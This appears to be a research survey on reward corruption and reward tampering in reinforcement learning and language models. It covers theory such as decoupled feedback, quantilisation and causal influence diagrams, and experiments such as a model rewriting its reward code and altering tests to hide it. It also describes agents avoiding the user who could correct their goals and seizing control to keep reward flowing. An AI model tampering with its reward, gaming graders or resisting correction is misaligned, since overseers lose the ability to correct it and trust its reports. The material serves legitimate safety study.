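For example, suppose an environment has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If an ordinary RL agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can rule out only true rewards of 1 and 0, because both states would have to be corrupt. A decoupled agent receives a report on both states' rewards in each state. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the agent can conclude that these are the true rewards, because both states would have to be corrupt for the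 reports to be false.

Under the general theorem, an agent can learn every intended reward if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt. If q = 1, three observations of a state are enough, because at least two must be right. The expected learning time is finite, but the proof gives only a loose bound on it. For 25 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 330 billion steps.

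Two proposed training methods seem able to meet the condition. In one, the agent learns values from stories, which can describe any situation and which it can hear in many places. In the other, a person occasionally carefully evaluates a situation, perhaps while the agent is back in the laboratory. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward function by watching a person, is a doubtful case, and researchers had disagreed about it. Some thought such an agent was safe because it uses its observations only as evidence.

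The paper's counterexample has two states. In the second, the agent always sees the person act as if they preferred to be there. Either they do prefer it, or the agent's sensors misreport their behavior in that state. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the first state offers no evidence either way. An agent that thinks corruption is the less likely explanation will stay in the second state forever, even if the person wanted the first. Everitt and colleagues found this case harder to construct than the equivalent one for RL, and they suggest that these agents may be less vulnerable than RL agents in practice.

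The majority vote works only when false reports come from a few sources. If storytellers share a prejudice, or an evaluator makes the same mistake about a situation every time, the reports will agree and still be wrong. The model also fixes the corruption function in advance, so it does not describe an agent that builds a delusion box and corrupts states that used to give accurate reports.

### Choosing at random among good options

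When no richer data is available, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent optimise less strongly, using a version of Jessica Taylor's quantilisation. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there. A corrupt state may have the highest observed reward, but the agent is no more likely to pick it than any other state on the list.

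If high rewards are common, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all N states make the list. At most q of these are corrupt, so the chance of picking an honest one is at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)N), and an honest one pays at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the long-run regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06, against nearly 1 for the agents that pick the best-looking state.

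They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning, a standard RL method, tries a random action one time in ten and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. The softmax version chooses at random but favours actions with higher estimates. The table gives the average intended reward per step.

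| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, but its average observed reward stayed at about 0.92, so anyone watching only the reward signal would have thought it was doing well. Randomness alone is not enough to avoid this problem, because the softmax agent still favoured the corrupt tile.

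With two or four goal tiles, the quantilising agent did about as well as expected. A random choice among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile should average 0.6 with two goals and 0.72 with four. With one goal it should average 0.45, but the agent got 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. Everitt and colleagues do not explain the shortfall. The grid also does not test their regret bound, because the bound requires high rewards to be common and at least 20 of the 25 tiles were worth only 0.1.

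That requirement is also the main reason to doubt that quantilisation would work against wireheading. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so a slightly lower threshold would have included many legitimate strategies. A hijacked signal might give far more reward than any legitimate strategy. The threshold would then have to be low enough to include legitimate strategies, and quantilisation would help only if there were far fewer ways to hijack the signal than to do the task.

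### Everitt's thesis and the 2018 report

Everitt's doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), argues that reward corruption remains a problem even when an agent is uncertain about its utility function, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In a June 2018 report, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter try to classify the known failures. They draw a diagram of everything that affects the agent's reward, with arrows from causes to effects. They then ask whether the designers could have got each function wrong or the agent could alter it, and whether each signal could mislead or the agent could tamper with it.

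They go through three arrangements: a reward function written in advance, a person who gives the rewards, and a reward predictor that keeps learning from people. The table pairs the main kinds of tampering with the remedies.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the reward signal | A program that maintains a computer system raises the variable holding its reward, then encrypts the system so that nobody can lower it | Score predicted futures with the present reward function |
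| The agent changes the reward function | A robot writes its own software update, with a function that always gives full marks | The same, in an agent that foresees changes to itself |
| The agent corrupts its observations | A surveillance system paid for low crime blacks out its cameras | Consider only plans defined on the agent's original actions and observations |
| The agent corrupts what people teach it | An agent manipulates the person whose judgements train its reward predictor | Decoupled feedback, or a different way of using the predictor |

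An agent could also pursue its reward function as written when its designers got that function wrong. An agent playing the video game Road Runner let itself be killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second level. Protection against tampering doesn't help in such cases, which is one reason to keep people involved after the agent starts work.

The remedy at the top of the table, simulation optimisation, later became current-reward-function optimisation. An ordinary RL agent maximises Σ γᵏ · r_k, the rewards r_k it expects to receive, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The alternative is to maximise

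Σ γᵏ · R_t(h_k)

where h_k is the predicted history of actions and observations up to step k, and R_t is the reward function the agent has now. Suppose a cleaning robot's function gives 1 whenever the camera shows no dirt, and cleaning the floor takes the first four of ten steps. Leaving discounting aside, honest work earns 6. Rewriting the function to give 1 always would earn an RL agent 10. An agent that uses the new formula predicts ten pictures of a dirty floor, scores them with its present function and gets 0, so it cleans.

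If the robot covers its camera, though, the predicted pictures show no dirt and the plan scores 10 under either formula, so observations need a separate remedy. Rohin Shah, who summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, describes this remedy as stopping an agent from building new observation channels, such as a delusion box. It is less clear that the remedy would stop a robot from pointing its existing camera at the clean half of the room.

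An agent that foresees changes to itself will guard its reward function against everyone, including designers who want to correct a mistake. Shah notes that an agent without this foresight accepts correction more easily but won't protect its goals, and that it is not obvious which kind of agent is better.

The report offers the most options for a reward predictor that keeps learning. The agent could score every plan with the current predictor, as if the predictor would never learn anything more. If the agent also ignores possible changes to itself, it has no reason to manipulate the people who train it, but it will keep starting plans and dropping them as the predictor changes. If it takes future training into account, it can stick to a plan, but it has a reason to influence the training. To avoid this, Everitt and Hutter propose a single Bayesian model that predicts both the world and the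 reward function. Another option is to use the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed some safe default policy. The agent can't corrupt this hypothetical feedback, but the method needs a default policy that would have gathered useful information and an accurate simulation of how people would have responded.

The report won first place in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize. Shah praised it for organising several older papers and considered the single Bayesian model "the clear winner", its only drawback being the amount of computation it needs. The 2017 results suggest another drawback, that an agent's data may be corrupt even if it has no motive to corrupt them. A Bayesian agent with no independent check on its rewards can end up with almost none of the intended reward.

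Shah worried that the guarantees depend on how one draws the diagram. For example, a person thinks better after a good night's sleep. One could describe this as a change to the person's policy, which an agent might have reason to resist or ignore, or as a fixed policy that takes tiredness as an input. The behavior is the same under both descriptions, but a theorem about changes to the policy applies to only the first.

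## 2019: reward tampering analysed with causal diagrams, and later tests

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) re-examined many of the failures from their 2018 report on alignment, using causal diagrams with rules for working out what an agent has reason to influence. A March 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, renames most of the designs, regroups the problems and changes the central example.

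### Reading a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows the variables in a decision problem as nodes with arrows between them. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Write Sₖ for the state of the world at step k, Aₖ for the agent's action, Rₖ for its reward and Θₖ for the reward function in force at that step. The route to reward that the designers have in mind is

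A₁ → S₂ → R₂

Here the agent changes the world and the reward function scores the result. If the agent can also alter the function, there is another route:

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

An agent can affect only variables downstream of its actions, and it has reason to affect them only if they are also upstream of its rewards. Any variable on a path from an action to a reward, such as Θ₂, may therefore be an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent has reason to bring about because it increases its reward.

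The rules make an exception for variables that affect the rewards only through the agent's own later decisions, because the agent gains only from the information they provide. For example, a robot that reads a map before choosing a corridor has a reason to want an accurate map, but no reason to want the map to show a particular corridor. In 2019 Everitt and Hutter counted an incentive as one to tamper only in the remaining cases, where the agent gains by controlling the variable.

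This method can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that there is one. If no path exists, the agent gains nothing by controlling the variable, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. A path may exist and still carry no influence, or not enough to be worth the effort. The 2019 text gives the example of a reward function that already assigns the maximum to every state, where the path through Θ₂ remains but the agent gains nothing by using it. A missing path rules out only the motive, since an agent might still damage its reward function by accident.

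### Rocks and diamonds

The main example is a grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = Θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_r · (rocks in the goal area)

In the 2019 text, the designers want diamonds, so they set the reward for each diamond in the goal area, Θ_d, to 1 and the reward for each rock, Θ_r, to −1. Each number has a tile in the grid and switches between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on that tile. A diamond and a rock together in the goal area earn 1 − 1 = 0 at first, but 2 after the agent switches Θ_r. A standard RL agent therefore switches Θ_r and collects both diamonds and rocks.

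In the 2021 revision, the agent starts with a mistaken reward function that favours rocks, and a user in the grid can correct it. This shows a difference between two versions of current-reward-function optimisation, since the agent foresees changes to the function in only one of them.

| Agent | How it plans | What it does in the 2021 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | Scores each future state with the function that will be in force then | Rewrites both parameters and collects everything |
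| Current reward function, planning for changes | Scores with today's function, and expects its later actions to follow whatever function it has by then | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Scores with today's function, and assumes its later actions will follow it too | Gathers diamonds, as intended |

Scoring with today's function removes the path from Θ₂ straight to the reward. For an agent that plans for changes, a longer path remains:

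A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent's current action affects its reward function at the next step, which affects its next action, A₂, and so how well things turn out according to its current reward function. This path runs through A₂, but the exception for information does not apply. Everitt and Hutter treat A₂ as the decision of a different agent, because a different reward function may guide it. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its reward function, as Omohundro predicted. That protection is useful against accidents and intruders, but in the revised grid it means running away from the only person who can correct the mistake.

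The agent that ignores changes wrongly assumes that a new reward function would not affect what it does. It has no reason to seek out the user or avoid them, so the user can make the correction. The 2019 text calls the two agents TI-aware and TI-unaware, and the revision calls them TI-considering and TI-ignoring. TI stands for "time inconsistency", as when an agent gathers rocks one day and clears them away the next.

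Ignoring changes to the reward function has drawbacks, which Everitt and Hutter described in 2019. If the parameter tiles lie on the shortest route, this agent will walk across them and have its goal reversed. It may also start processes that nobody can stop. Suppose it can launch an unstoppable diamond-making process, and it correctly predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function after that. It launches the process anyway, because its current reward function values every diamond. The user can still correct the agent afterwards, but can't stop the process.

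Both agents need a way to apply the current reward function to states they have only imagined. This is often easy, because the reward function is usually a computer program. Learning to predict the reward signal instead is unsafe, because an agent that has stepped on the tiles a few times by chance will learn that this leads to high reward, and will then plan to do it.

The argument that the TI-ignoring agent has no reason to tamper also requires the reward function to be private and state-based. "Private" means that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a trading partner can read the agent's code and offers better terms to agents with some other goal, the agent may gain by changing its goal. "State-based" means that the function scores the world, not the future reward function. The revision lists both conditions as assumptions, while the 2019 text states the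 privacy condition alongside its model and gives both in a footnote.

### Learning the intended reward

If people keep giving feedback while the agent works, the agent can try to influence that feedback. In one 2019 example, a program runs a city and learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon uses it to approve everything it does. In 2019 Everitt and Hutter treated tampering with feedback as a third kind of tampering, separate from tampering with the reward function or with its inputs. The revised paper counts it as tampering with the reward function, leaving two kinds.

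An appendix to the 2019 text gives a small example. An expert, who always tells the truth, has told the agent that the user wants diamonds. A fool always answers "rocks". The agent has two actions left. Gathering rocks always succeeds, but gathering diamonds succeeds only one time in four, and a success gives a reward of 1 if it matches the latest feedback. Trying for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering rocks has an expected reward of 0 + 1 = 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. A TI-ignoring agent scores both plans by the feedback it already has, so it values the rocks at 0 and tries for diamonds.

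The other two designs let the agent take its future learning into account without giving it a reason to steer that learning. In direct learning, which the 2019 text calls uninfluenceable reward modelling, the agent's reward depends directly on the intended reward function, Θ*. The agent never observes Θ* and treats feedback only as evidence about it. Feedback can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent has reason to make feedback more informative, but not more favourable. The algebra is the same as in the 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning.

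This requires a well-specified likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each piece of feedback for every possible Θ* and every state of the world. The designers have to supply this rule because the agent never sees Θ* and so cannot learn it from data. Suppose the agent has not met the expert and thinks rocks and diamonds equally likely to be what the user wants. If its likelihood correctly describes the fool, hearing "rocks" leaves the probability of rocks at 50%. If the designers wrongly believed that the fool was right nine times out of ten, the same answer raises that probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. The agent then has no motive to deceive itself, but it will consult the fool and act on the answer.

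Direct learning is also easy to program wrongly. A natural shortcut is to make a best guess at Θ* from the data so far and score every imagined future with it. As the revision points out, this produces a TI-ignoring agent. A direct learner has to work out what it would have learned during each imagined future.

The counterfactual reward function develops the 2018 proposal to use the feedback that a safe policy would have received. The agent predicts what will happen under a plan, including the feedback it will receive, and uses this prediction to estimate people's intentions, Θ*. It then works out what feedback people with those intentions would have given under the safe policy, and scores the plan with the reward function that this hypothetical feedback would produce. If the safe policy never visits the fool, asking the fool changes the real feedback but not the hypothetical feedback.

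In 2019 Everitt and Hutter suggested running the TI-ignoring, direct-learning and counterfactual designs together and letting them vote on actions or veto one another's plans. This may give less protection than it seems to, because the direct-learning and counterfactual agents both need a likelihood to estimate Θ*, so a single mistake in the likelihood could mislead two of the three voters.

### Fooling the reward function

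An agent can leave its reward function unchanged but feed it false inputs. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its camera, or another agent might glue a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. Having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function does not prevent this.

One remedy in the revision is a history-based reward, which scores the whole record of actions and observations instead of the latest image. The function can then give less reward for diamonds that appear just after the agent has glued something to its camera. This approach resembles Dewey's observation-utility maximiser and has the same weakness, because the designers have to foresee every trick.

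The other remedy is a belief-based reward (in the 2019 text, a model-based reward), which develops Hibbard's idea of scoring the world as the agent's model represents it. An agent that knows it has glued up a picture does not believe there are more diamonds. But the agent's beliefs must be interpretable, so that the designers can find the part of its internal state that represents the number of diamonds in the goal area. If they pick a part that instead represents the number of diamonds visible to the camera, the agent can again increase its reward with the picture.

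Everitt and Hutter argued in 2019 that this agent would not tamper with its own beliefs, even though it seems to have an incentive to, because it chooses a plan using the beliefs it has now. If it predicts that gathering diamonds will put two in the goal area and that editing its memory will put none there, it will choose gathering, however many diamonds it would believe were there after the edit.

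That argument treats the agent as a single planner. In practice, the part of a system that searches for plans often finds plans that exploit errors in the part that predicts their results. Everitt and Hutter thought this would usually make the system ineffective, which is less worrying than a capable system with the wrong goal. They also noted that the question may be subtler for "model-free" agents, which learn to act without planning from an explicit model.

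### A boxed agent with short-term goals

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let the agent maximise its reward signal but limit what it can gain by seizing power. The agent's computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, with a reward of 0 for any remaining steps. Any reward from taking over the outside world would therefore come too late to count. Cohen and colleagues warn that a reassuring causal diagram is not enough, because the agent has to learn how its reward works. It might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which somebody outside could alter later. They therefore make the agent favour models that need little memory to predict an episode, and assume that the dangerous models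 need more. Under that assumption, they prove that with a severe enough penalty on memory, the agent will probably settle on harmless models eventually. The algorithm requires far too much computation to run. The agent also still has an incentive to give the operator a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

These arguments all concern an agent that chooses actions because it predicts they will score well. Everitt and Hutter presented incentives as a guide to what agents do as their abilities increase without limit, but acknowledged that real behavior also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed.

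In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, turned this gap into a general objection in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In most modern training, a program uses the reward to adjust a network's parameters, so that whatever the network did before a high reward becomes more likely. This process doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone want it. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin might end up caring about rubbish in bins, or might just acquire habits. It would learn to press its own reward button only if it pressed the button during training. If it understood that pressing the button would change what it cares about, it would have Omohundro's reason to leave the button alone.

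Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made the opposite case the same year, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. They imagine a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. It can easily test which is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the best plan is to keep the card there and stop anyone from removing it. They assume that the agent forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer. They also assume that seizing control is possible and that the agent can outwit people who resist.

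This does not refute Turner, because it assumes an agent that already tries to maximise whatever its reward turns out to be. A robot whose goal is to get rubbish into bins has no reason to use the card. But Turner's argument shows only that training need not produce a reward maximiser. It gives little reason for confidence about a system that happens to find a way to tamper during training, since training would then reinforce the tampering. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens and whether such systems go on to tamper in new situations.

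### Tests on trained systems

In 2020 Kumar, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind built REALab, a simulated world in which feedback reaches the agent through physical blocks that it can push. Standard RL agents learned to move the blocks. The researchers had more success with decoupled approval, which is related to the decoupled feedback described in 2017. The agent takes one action but receives a judgement on another, which it draws independently from the same policy. Tampering may then distort the judgement, but it does not specifically raise the score for tampering.

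In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward, which it had not had in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about one in 730), and in seven of those it also altered tests in a way that hid the change. A model not trained on these tasks never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. The first model's rate is low, but the result counts against the more comforting reading of Turner's argument. Nobody had rewarded the model for editing its reward function, so it must have generalised from milder kinds of cheating.

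A simpler experiment, first released in November 2025, let models mark their own work. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
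|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score; the self-grade has no effect |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The self-grade |

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition and close to zero or negative in the honest condition.

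The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score low. A model that graded a decent summary 0.75 would appear to inflate the grade by 0.55 if the summary's ROUGE score were 0.20.

The experiment shows that training models on grades they give themselves makes those grades useless as a measure of their work, which matters because developers increasingly use models' own judgements in training. It is a weaker test of wireheading, because the selfgrade condition gave no reward for good work and the models never had to choose between doing the task and faking the result. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, and Africa and Ting suggest it may have treated the task as an additional source of reward.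 But correct answers earned it nothing, and it may simply have kept an ability it already had. The results also fit both sides of the dispute over reward, since training that reinforces high grades will produce them whether or not the model has any notion of reward.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report related behavior in a much larger model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. The 2019 paper distinguishes gaming, which exploits flaws in a measure as it stands, from tampering, which interferes with the process that produces the measure. Writing an answer to suit a grader's known weaknesses is gaming, and editing the grading program is tampering, so trying to game a grade does not by itself count as tampering. The line is hardest to draw when a model gives its grader false evidence, such as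 made-up test results. Everitt and Hutter class faking a reward function's inputs as tampering, but allow that it can also be seen as a special case of gaming.
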